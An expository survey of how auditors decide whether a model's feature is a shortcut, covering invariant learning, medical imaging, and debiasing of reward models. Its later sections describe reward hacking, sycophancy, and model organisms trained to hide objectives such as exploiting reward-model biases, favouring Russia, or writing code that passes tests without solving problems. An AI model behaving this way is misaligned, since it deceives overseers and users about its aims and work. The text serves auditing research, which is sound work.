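Editing one factor in an image may show that a classifier's diagnosis depends on the chest drain, and editing another may show that it also depends on the lung. These results do not show which dependence is a shortcut. To decide that, the auditor needs information that the images and labels do not contain, even if the method has recovered every factor perfectly.

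### Two processes behind the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a small example with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$. Each is 0 or 1, and $Y$ is 1 half the time. The data come from two environments of equal size, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. In the merged data, the features agree with the label in these proportions:

| | $X_2 = Y$ | $X_2 \ne Y$ |
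|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = Y$ | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| $X_1 \ne Y$ | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Suppose that $X_1$ is the core feature. It is a fair coin, and the label copies it with probability 0.75. The shortcut $X_2$ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average. Multiplying gives the table:

$$0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375, \qquad 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125$$
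$$0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125, \qquad 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$$

Now suppose that $X_2$ is the core feature and the label copies it with probability 0.85. $X_1$ is the shortcut, and it copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average. The four products are the same as before. An algorithm that receives only $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ has to treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

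Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to data in general. They define the core features $X_v$ as the direct causes of the label. Suppose that these and the spurious features $X_s$ produced the merged data, with $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$. Then a different choice of core features, $X_v'$, and spurious features, $X_s'$, can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels once suitable noise is added. The sets $X_v'$ and $X_s$ overlap, so the alternative treats at least one truly spurious feature as core. Unlike the theorems about unlabelled data, which left open what the factors are, this one applies even to an auditor who already knows them. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that core and spurious features are equally useful for describing an image, so a method that chooses which images to label by scoring unlabelled ones can't tell the two kinds of feature apart.

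### Coloured MNIST and its mirror image

If $X_1$ is the digit's shape and $X_2$ is its colour, the first process generates Coloured MNIST. Lin and colleagues used the second process to build MCOLOR, in which the label follows the colour and the shape is the shortcut. In both test sets, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Coloured MNIST: training | Coloured MNIST: test | MCOLOR: training | MCOLOR: test |
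|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF (gives more weight to a biased model's mistakes) | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL (infers environments) | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM (receives the true environments) | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

Each of the three methods without environment labels has almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected if the methods cannot distinguish the datasets. IRM, the method from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, is the only one that behaves differently on the two datasets, and the only one that does well on both.

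EIIL comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It starts from an ordinary trained classifier, the reference model, and sorts the training examples into two artificial environments. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's representation of an image, features that are safe to use should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_2]$$

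EIIL searches for the split that most violates this equation for the reference model, then trains a new model to satisfy the equation across that split. On Coloured MNIST, the reference model relies on colour because it predicts the label better than digit shape does. The ideal split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The relationship between colour and label then reverses between environments, so the new model ignores colour.

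On MCOLOR, colour is again the better predictor, and the reference model again relies on it. But here colour is the core feature, and EIIL trains the new model to ignore it.

Creager and colleagues had found the same weakness by varying the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST. When more than 20% of labels were flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. When less than 10% were flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every setting, but building it requires knowing the shortcut.

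When the assumption holds, EIIL can improve worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it raised this accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that received the group labels. Reference models that had not finished training worked better, and Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

### Simplicity and correlation as stand-ins

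EIIL in effect treats whatever an ordinary model prefers as spurious. Other methods treat the simpler feature as spurious, or the feature most correlated with the label, as SITAR does with its latents. In both of Lin and colleagues' datasets, colour is simpler than shape and more correlated with the label, but it is spurious in only one of them, so each of these rules gives the wrong answer on the other.

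The rules also have exceptions outside constructed examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites evidence that models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the relevant feature. It also argues that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, since a spurious correlation can be perfect. An auditor would need a reason to think such a rule holds for this archive before basing a verdict on it.

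### Known environments

If the worked table recorded each example's environment, the auditor could compare how often each feature agrees with the label in each environment. In the first process, $X_1$ agrees 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, $X_2$ stays at 85% while $X_1$ drops from 80% to 70%. In both processes, the core feature is the one whose agreement rate is the same across environments.

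Reliably distinguishing 80% from 90% takes more than 100 images per environment. With 100, the difference has a standard error of five percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 per environment, the standard error is 1.6 points.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out the requirements for a linear model with Gaussian variables. Let $\gamma$ measure how much the spurious features shift between environments when the core features stay the same. If $k$ of $d$ dimensions are core and there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments, the number of examples needed in each is roughly

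$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number of examples needed, so two very different hospitals can be more informative than many similar ones. If the relation between the label and the spurious features is identical everywhere, no amount of data is enough. The differences between hospitals must also affect every spurious direction. The paper's general condition requires $d-k+1$ environments, which means six hospitals for five spurious dimensions, although fewer can be enough if the shifts have a simpler structure.

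A practical check is to compute each factor's correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. In the first process above, this range is 0 for $X_1$ and 0.2 for $X_2$. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity this way before blaming the algorithm for a failure of invariant learning.

Finding the core features can also be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues prove, assuming a related search problem is hard, that exhaustive search can succeed where no efficient algorithm does. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method. An auditor with a short list of factors can often run an exhaustive search, since there are only 4,845 ways to choose four core features from 20.

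According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), when the training environments are very similar and a spurious feature predicts well enough, the standard IRM penalty may be so small that the method accepts the feature as a core one.

The approach assumes that the core feature's relation to the label is the same everywhere and that the shortcut's relation varies. Chest drains can violate the second assumption, because if every hospital treats collapsed lungs the same way, the drain's relation to the label will look as stable as the lung's. The first assumption fails if hospitals have different thresholds for diagnosing a collapse. The same appearance of the lung then leads to different labels, and the auditor may flag the lung as a shortcut.

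### Auxiliary variables

Often nobody has sorted the data into environments, but each image comes with something like a date, a location or a device. Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses such a variable, $Z$. It splits the data by a learned function $\rho(Z)$ and measures how much a separate classifier for each part would improve on a shared one:

$$\sum_k \big[R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi)\big]$$

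Here $\Phi$ is the set of features in use, $R_k$ is the loss in part $k$, $\omega$ is the shared classifier and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to part $k$ alone. ZIN searches for the split that maximizes this penalty and for features that keep it small.

Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known. ZIN identifies the core features if

1. $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every split $\rho$, so that $Z$ says nothing more about the label once the core features are known;
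2. for each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some split gives $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0$, so that its relation to the label changes.

Some milder assumptions also apply, such as that every feature adds information about the label. Lin and colleagues prove that both numbered conditions are also necessary. Their main theorem covers selecting from features that are already separate, which suits an auditor with a list of clean latents. They give no guarantee for general nonlinear feature extractors.

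In the worked example's first process, knowing the environment lowers the uncertainty about the label given $X_2$ from 0.610 to 0.595 bits and leaves the uncertainty given $X_1$ unchanged. Both conditions hold, but by a small margin.

The first condition explains why an auditor can't make environments out of the images and labels themselves. If $\rho$ can depend on the label, it can put all positive cases in one part and all negative cases in the other. The label is then certain within each part, so even the core feature appears unstable. Lin and colleagues show that assigning each training example its own weight, as EIIL does, violates the condition in the same way.

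A variable that causes the label, or is caused by it, also fails as an auxiliary variable. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise types of land cover from satellite data that excluded Africa, then tested them on Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with standard training, 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. They think climate did worse than location because climate helps to predict the land cover itself.

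On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.6% with standard training to 67.3% when ZIN received seven other annotations, such as age and glasses. With only one annotation, it did not rise. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which may be an effect of the label because smiling lifts the cheeks. The paper advises against using such annotations. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the conditions hold, and the auditor has to justify them from knowledge of how the data arose.

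### Causal knowledge of the task

Knowing how a correlation arose can sometimes settle whether a factor is a shortcut without comparing environments. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water. But if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, that correlation comes from how the photographs were collected and would disappear in a different collection. Correlations created by sampling are spurious for almost any use, but judging those that exist in the world requires deciding what the task is.

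Defining core features as causes of the label does not always work in medicine. A collapsed lung causes a visible edge in the X-ray, and it also leads a doctor to insert a drain. Both features are effects of the disease. Timing distinguishes them, because the edge is there before treatment and the drain only afterwards.

A correlation without direct causation can also be useful. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night would still help predict the tide.

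Causal reasoning depends on having the right causal account. By Theorem 1, the data may not show an auditor that the account they assumed is wrong.

### Human judgement

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers to see on what grounds researchers call a correlation spurious. Only 4% used a causal definition. The other grounds are listed below, and a paper could use more than one.

| Ground for objecting to a feature | Share of papers | What an auditor has to specify |
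|---|---|---|
| It will not hold in new data | 44% | which new data |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% | the task |
| Its use does harm | 28% | which harms, and to whom |
| A person would not use it | 18% | which people, and why a model should imitate them |

These grounds can conflict. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, because those groups attract more abuse. The correlation is stable, so it may well hold in new data, but a filter that uses it will penalise innocent mentions of those groups. If the aim is a system that outperforms doctors, a feature that a doctor would not use should not be rejected on that ground alone.

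Relevance seems the most natural criterion for an audit, but it depends on which labels are available as well as on the picture. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" in which an angler poses with the fish. The angler is irrelevant only because "tench" is one of the available labels and "angler" is not.

A judge needs a written statement of the model's intended use before seeing any factors. Without one, two judges can agree about what a factor represents but disagree about whether it is a shortcut.

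### Cues that people cannot see

A judge can also fail to recognise the factor. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed the photographs, varying the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one.

As this share rose, the trained networks became better at telling the compression settings apart, and compression interfered more with their object recognition. When the correlations were strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs compressed in the same class-specific way, so the networks were using the compression traces. They also became better at predicting resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

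Natural correlations of this kind are much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and classes was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but other differences in training may have contributed. In the controlled experiment, weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

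Such a factor could easily mislead someone who interprets latents by looking at pictures. Stojnić and colleagues found that, among web images with camera data, photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. If a latent tracked long focal lengths, many of its strongest examples might show football, and a judge would probably label it "football" and approve it.

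Comparing each latent with the camera model, compression setting and other file data would expose many of these cases. Recompressing all the images identically and rerunning the model tests whether it relies on compression. Traces of the camera and compression are legitimate evidence when the task is to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the networks most sensitive to these traces were noticeably better at that task.

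Medicine has similar cases. *ShortKit-ML* cites a finding that the model of the scanner strongly predicts hip fracture labels. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which human experts are not thought to be able to do. The researchers found no specific image feature that explained how the networks did this.

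Heatmaps can't settle whether a factor is a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* found that a network for eye photographs could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it. Human judgment can't always settle it either, because a cue that nobody can see may still be legitimate. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts that one network predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. Common sense is enough to reject that link, but it would also reject a genuine sign of disease that medicine has not yet described.

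### Age, sex and race in medicine

Even a visible and well-understood factor may be either a legitimate feature or a shortcut, depending on how heavily the model relies on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. A model that ignores such facts can perform worse, but one that relies on them too heavily makes errors for atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer.

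They therefore define a shortcut more narrowly than usual. Using an attribute counts as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and the user decides what "considerably" means. To test for this, they gave a classifier a second output that predicts the patient's age. They trained 125 models, strengthening or reversing that output's influence on training so that the models encoded age to different degrees. They considered a model fair if its error rates did not change with age. If the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, that suggests a shortcut.

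For fluid around the lungs, patients with the condition were on average only about three years older than those without it. Models that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair (rank correlation 0.22). When Brown and colleagues widened the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67, and when they balanced the ages, it was no longer significant. For acne, the age gap was almost 19 years, but the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. They conclude that a shortcut was present for fluid and not detected for acne, but 0.22 and 0.18 are too close to support opposite conclusions. The acne result does show that a large age gap need not produce a strong shortcut.

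In the experiment's original data on fluid around the lungs, encoding less information about age made the models a little fairer but less accurate overall, so someone has to make a value judgement about how much accuracy to give up. In a separate test on enlarged hearts, with race as the attribute, some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so it is much easier to argue against using race there.

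Whether an attribute has a known physical basis also matters. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound at several institutions, which is consistent with known differences in the heart. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not generalize well, and seemed to come from confounders.

Brown and colleagues recommend consulting subject experts and patient groups about plausible links between an attribute and the disease. The auditor should ask about the model's specific use, because the answer may differ between predicting who will fall ill and reading an X-ray.

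### A record of the verdict

Because the verdict rests on more than the data, the auditor should write down the reasons so that others can dispute them. A record for the chest drain might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Alert doctors to collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet |
| Factor | Chest drain; the latent recurred in five training runs and matched drain labels on 200 new X-rays |
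| Reliance | Removing the drain changed the diagnosis in 60 of 200 X-rays; sham edits changed it in 4 |
| Source of the correlation | Doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung |
| Evidence from environments | Inconclusive: the correlation is about the same at all three hospitals |
| Verdict and reason | Shortcut, because the patients the system is meant for have no drain |
| Who judged | Two radiologists, separately, after reading the intended use |
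| Where the verdict does not apply | A system that checks whether drains are in the right place |
| What would reopen it | A change in the intended use, or evidence that the edits also altered the lung |

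## Auditing language models and reward models

Most chatbots owe part of their behaviour to a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, using the formula

$$P(y^w \text{ preferred to } y^l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)$$

Here $y^w$ is the response people preferred, $y^l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores.

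A shortcut in a reward model can do more harm than one in an ordinary classifier, because training a language model with that reward model rewards it for exploiting the shortcut. Suppose people preferred longer answers because those answers tended to be more informative. The reward model may learn to score length itself, and the language model then learns to pad its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Other common shortcuts are formatting, a confident tone and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

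### Suppressing formatting features in reward models

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used SAEs to reduce the influence of Markdown, the markup behind bold text, headings and bullet points. Their method doesn't retrain the reward model:

1. Have a language model write 500 responses in Markdown, with a plain version of each that keeps the same words. A program confirms that the plain versions contain no markup, much as UNMASK checks its edits in code.
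2. Run both versions through the reward model, encode the activations with the SAEs, and average each latent over the text to get $\bar z_j$.
3. For each latent $j$ and pair $i$, compute the difference $d_{ij} = \bar z_j(\text{Markdown}) - \bar z_j(\text{plain})$. Then rank the latents by

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the mean of the differences and $\bar\sigma_j$ their variance, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

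4. Set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero whenever the reward model scores a response, and replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

The researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct response with a wrong one. The table shows how often the correct response got the higher score, averaged over the six models. The last column gives results for a simpler method that doesn't use an SAE and subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer.

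| Pairs | Unchanged model | Ten latents suppressed | Average difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct response has the better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal: both have the same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard: the wrong response has the better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

The method reduced reliance on formatting but did not eliminate it. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard pairs and hardly changed on the normal pairs. A reward model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on the easy and hard pairs, but the gap between them fell only from 42 points to almost 30, so about 70% of it remains. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style, such as length.

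Sun and colleagues conclude from the last column that debiasing requires an SAE. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the simpler method probably removes the same difference several times. In these networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a difference that appears at layer 1 is still present at layer 9, and subtracting it at each layer removes too much. Two of the six models ended up with about 20% accuracy on easy pairs and 81% on hard ones, which indicates a strong preference for plain text. Removing the direction at only one layer would be a fairer comparison. The main comparison also lacks a control that only reconstructs the activations, even though reconstruction alone changes the scores.

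The SAEs came from Llama-3.1-8B, the language model underlying all six reward models. They reconstructed the reward models' activations well up to layer 9 and poorly after that, so the researchers searched only layers 0 to 9. Most of the formatting latents they found were in layers 1 to 3, which makes sense for markup. Because the search covered only early layers, it can't show whether later layers contain a more abstract preference for tidy answers.

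Latents the researchers identified in one reward model also worked in the other five, but the side effects varied. In Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and by ten points on normal pairs. Models with a common origin can therefore encode formatting in similar ways but rely on it to different degrees. An auditor who finds a shortcut in one reward model should test each related model separately.

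The method also worked on a Gemma-based reward model and for a different shortcut, politeness. Adding polite phrases to the wrong responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness latents raised it to 66.0%. In each case, however, someone had to name the shortcut before writing the pairs.

### Supervision to give each coordinate a meaning

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) work with a list of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. They edit only the last step of the reward model, which computes the score as $w \cdot h + b$ from the final activation $h$. To find the attributes, they train an SAE-like network on the differences in $h$ between preferred and rejected responses.

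Sparsity alone doesn't determine which coordinate represents which attribute, so the researchers reserve one coordinate for each attribute and add three kinds of supervision. Measured differences between real responses, such as word counts, tie each coordinate to its attribute. Controlled rewrites, such as a longer and a shorter version of a response, fix which direction means "more". Just as a sham edit of an X-ray controls for traces of editing, a third term absorbs the changes that all rewrites share, to keep them out of the reserved coordinates.

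On held-out data, the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.55 with their attributes. In an ordinary SAE trained on the same pairs, the best latent for each attribute had an average correlation of only 0.26. Removing the measured differences but keeping the rewrites lowered the correlation to 0.17. An auditor should therefore not assume that an SAE contains a clean latent for length just because length varies a lot in the data.

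To reduce the model's dependence on attribute $a$, Liu and colleagues compute the covariance $C_a$ between the activation and the attribute's coordinate, and change the weights to

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

When $\lambda = 1$, $w' \cdot C_a$ is zero, so the new score has no covariance with the coordinate. For a new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct using only the responses and their scores, without human preference labels.

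Combining several corrections raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a third benchmark. These gains were larger than those from two methods that retrain the reward model. Editing along the SAE's own dictionary direction instead of $C_a$ raised accuracy by only about half a point on each benchmark. A coordinate can therefore track an attribute reasonably well even when its dictionary direction is of little use for changing the model's behaviour.

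Using the covariance has a cost, because it can't distinguish reliance from correlation. Suppose $h$ contains just the quality and the length of a response, each with variance one, and their correlation is 0.5. A reward model with $w = (1, 0)$ scores only quality. But $C_a = (0.5, 1)$ for length, so the full correction gives

$$w' = (1, 0) - \frac{0.5}{1.25}\,(0.5, 1) = (0.8, -0.4)$$

The corrected model penalises length, whereas the original ignored it. Liu and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much a correction may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. But two of their three benchmarks focus on pairs in which style and quality conflict, where a bias against length could even improve the result.

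Their test of the effect on language models is therefore more reassuring. They trained Qwen3-4B with the original reward and with the corrected one. The correction reduced the average answer from 331 words to 285 and raised quality, as rated by another language model, from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. In a second language model, it also shortened the answers but left quality unchanged. Sycophancy fell in both trained models.

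### What theorems guarantee for reward models

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to recover the core features as a block and train the reward model on that block alone. They assume that a smooth, reversible process generates each prompt and response from two groups of latent factors. $Z_S$ depends on an observed variable $S$, such as response length, and $Z_C$ is independent of $S$. By their first theorem, $Z_C$ is block-identifiable if $S$ affects $Z_S$ richly enough, even when $S$ takes only two values.

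The precise condition is essentially the one in Shrestha and Fu's two-domain theorem, with values of $S$ in place of domains. Rotated Gaussian factors are a counterexample here too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery for ordinary continuous factors.

The definition of $Z_C$ also poses a problem. If correct answers in the data tend to be longer, as is normal when length is a shortcut, then correctness is not independent of length and counts as spurious. An auditor who forced the representation to be independent of length would lose some information about correctness.

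Ng and colleagues' method, a VAE with a penalty on dependence between the recovered block and $S$, still did better than ordinary training. To test sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers in the training data, then varied how often correct answers contained it in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. A second experiment used shoe reviews, with training data in which positive reviews were about colour and negative ones about size. Their method's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. These are clear improvements, but 63% is low for a choice between two answers. Neither experiment tested length.

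A second theorem doesn't require the shortcut to be measured. It uses several human judges, each of whom bases their ratings on some of the latent factors. If the ratings are linear in those factors and the judges vary enough, the factors all the judges share are identifiable as a block. Suppose three judges all value correctness and clarity, but one also likes long answers, another likes flattery and the third likes bullet points. The shared block then contains only correctness and clarity.

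The shared factors are the core features only if every judge uses all the core features and no shortcut appeals to every judge. If all three judges like long answers, length ends up in the shared block, and no one can detect the mistake from the ratings. Ng and colleagues did not test this version, but the result suggests that developers should record which person made each comparison, since pooling the answers discards information that may help expose a shortcut.

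Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a similar split without naming the shortcut. Their encoder divides the activation $h$ into a causal part $z^c$ and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$, and the score depends only on $z^c$. Leaving out two terms that limit how much information each part carries, the encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\|h - \hat h(z^c, z^{nc})\|^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc})$$

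The first term is the loss for predicting preferences. The second ensures that the two parts together preserve the activation. The third is an adversarial loss against a predictor that guesses the preferences from $z^{nc}$.

The supporting mathematics bounds how much information $z^c$ contains about the reward and about $h$, but it doesn't show that $z^c$ consists of the true causes of people's preferences. The third term seems to keep shortcuts out of $z^{nc}$, where they belong, because they predict preferences in the training data. The second term then favours storing them in $z^c$.

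The experiments are more encouraging than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, then tested on data where the prefix appeared equally often in both. The table shows accuracy on test data of the same kind as the training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Change from training without the added prefix |
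|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM (limits information, no split) | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| Split into causal and non-causal parts | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

InfoRM already prevents most of the damage, so its limit on information may matter more than the split. A fixed prefix is also much easier to ignore than real sycophancy, which can be worded in any way.

To test for reliance on length, the researchers grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. With the split, these averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models' averages varied much more and tended to be lower for longer solutions. Because the groups contain different solutions, rescoring longer and shorter versions of the same solution would test reliance on length more directly.

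### Good reasoning or finished answers?

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues described a set of SAE features that seemed to distinguish good reasoning from bad. They used solutions that a language model had produced during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They took 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 as examples of good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as examples of bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions.

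The researchers measured class separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if each example is much closer to its own class than to the other and near 0 if the classes overlap. The score was 0.005 across all the features, and rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and compressed them into a two-dimensional map. Two of these features had plausible interpretations. One responded to mathematical symbols and the other to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember".

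The high-reward and low-reward solutions also differed in length and format. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 for low-reward ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% and 69% of them, respectively, and the reasoning section was complete in 100% and 83%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, with no access to the language model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.83. Length, a complete reasoning section and a boxed answer were enough on their own to reach 0.70.

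Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. The controls clearly show that the surface of the text is enough to separate the classes, but they provide weaker evidence about completeness in particular. The figure of 0.70 has a margin of 0.20, and removing the cues for a finished answer barely affected the word-frequency classifier. Differences in topic or difficulty could also explain part of the result. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions that are all complete and answer the same problems would distinguish these explanations.

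A published SAE trained on ordinary text showed no such separation in the same activations. Its silhouette score was 0.012, and none of its features passed the selection threshold. The score of 0.79 therefore depends on training the SAE, choosing the features and measuring the separation on the same 2,000 solutions. Measuring the separation on new solutions would have been a fairer test.

Completeness is a shortcut if the auditor wants a measure of reasoning, since a wrong solution can also end with a boxed answer. But a reward model for homework help should probably prefer finished solutions.

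### The hidden-objective exercise

All these experiments began with a shortcut or a pair of classes that the researchers had chosen. In 2025, four teams tried the harder task of finding an objective hidden in a language model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

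This shows that people can discover an unnamed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. The success rate also doesn't isolate what SAEs contributed, because the teams could use other tools.

In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented an automated version of the exercise, in which an AI agent could chat with a model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the interpretability tools pointed the agent to the possibility that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this from the model's behaviour. The internal evidence only had to suggest a hypothesis, which is much easier than proving that a latent represents one factor and nothing else.

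### AuditBench and the limited benefit of SAEs

In February 2026, AuditBench turned the search for hidden behaviours in language models into a repeatable test. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours include flattering the user, agreeing with users' mistakes and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They aren't necessarily shortcuts, but finding them is similar to finding a shortcut because the auditor isn't told which factor to look for.

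The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools, for 896 runs per set. Small differences between tools are still weak evidence, because the runs cover only 14 behaviours.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat access alone. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a second model to generate prompts. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. One tool that altered the activations to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they did not have.

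The success of text continuation depended heavily on how a model learned its behaviour. When the model learned from documents describing the behaviour, the tool succeeded in over 80% of runs, probably because the model reproduced parts of those documents. When the model learned from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and hardly at all after the stronger kind of training against admitting the behaviour. A behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may not come from such documents, so 58% may be optimistic for real audits.

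SAEs did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of the model with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes.

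In another case, the hidden behaviour was to write programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a useful clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, since an agent can have evidence that could identify the behaviour and still miss it.

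### Why SAEs help in some audits and not others

SteerRM and AuditBench differ mainly in what the researchers knew in advance. Sun and colleagues could compare texts that differed only in formatting, so any latent that changed consistently was related to formatting. The SAE tool in AuditBench instead used the same 50 general prompts for every model, which may miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. If 2% of general prompts touch on the relevant subject, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 will. An auditor should therefore choose prompts from the situations in which the model will work, and add others whenever a feature suggests a new subject.

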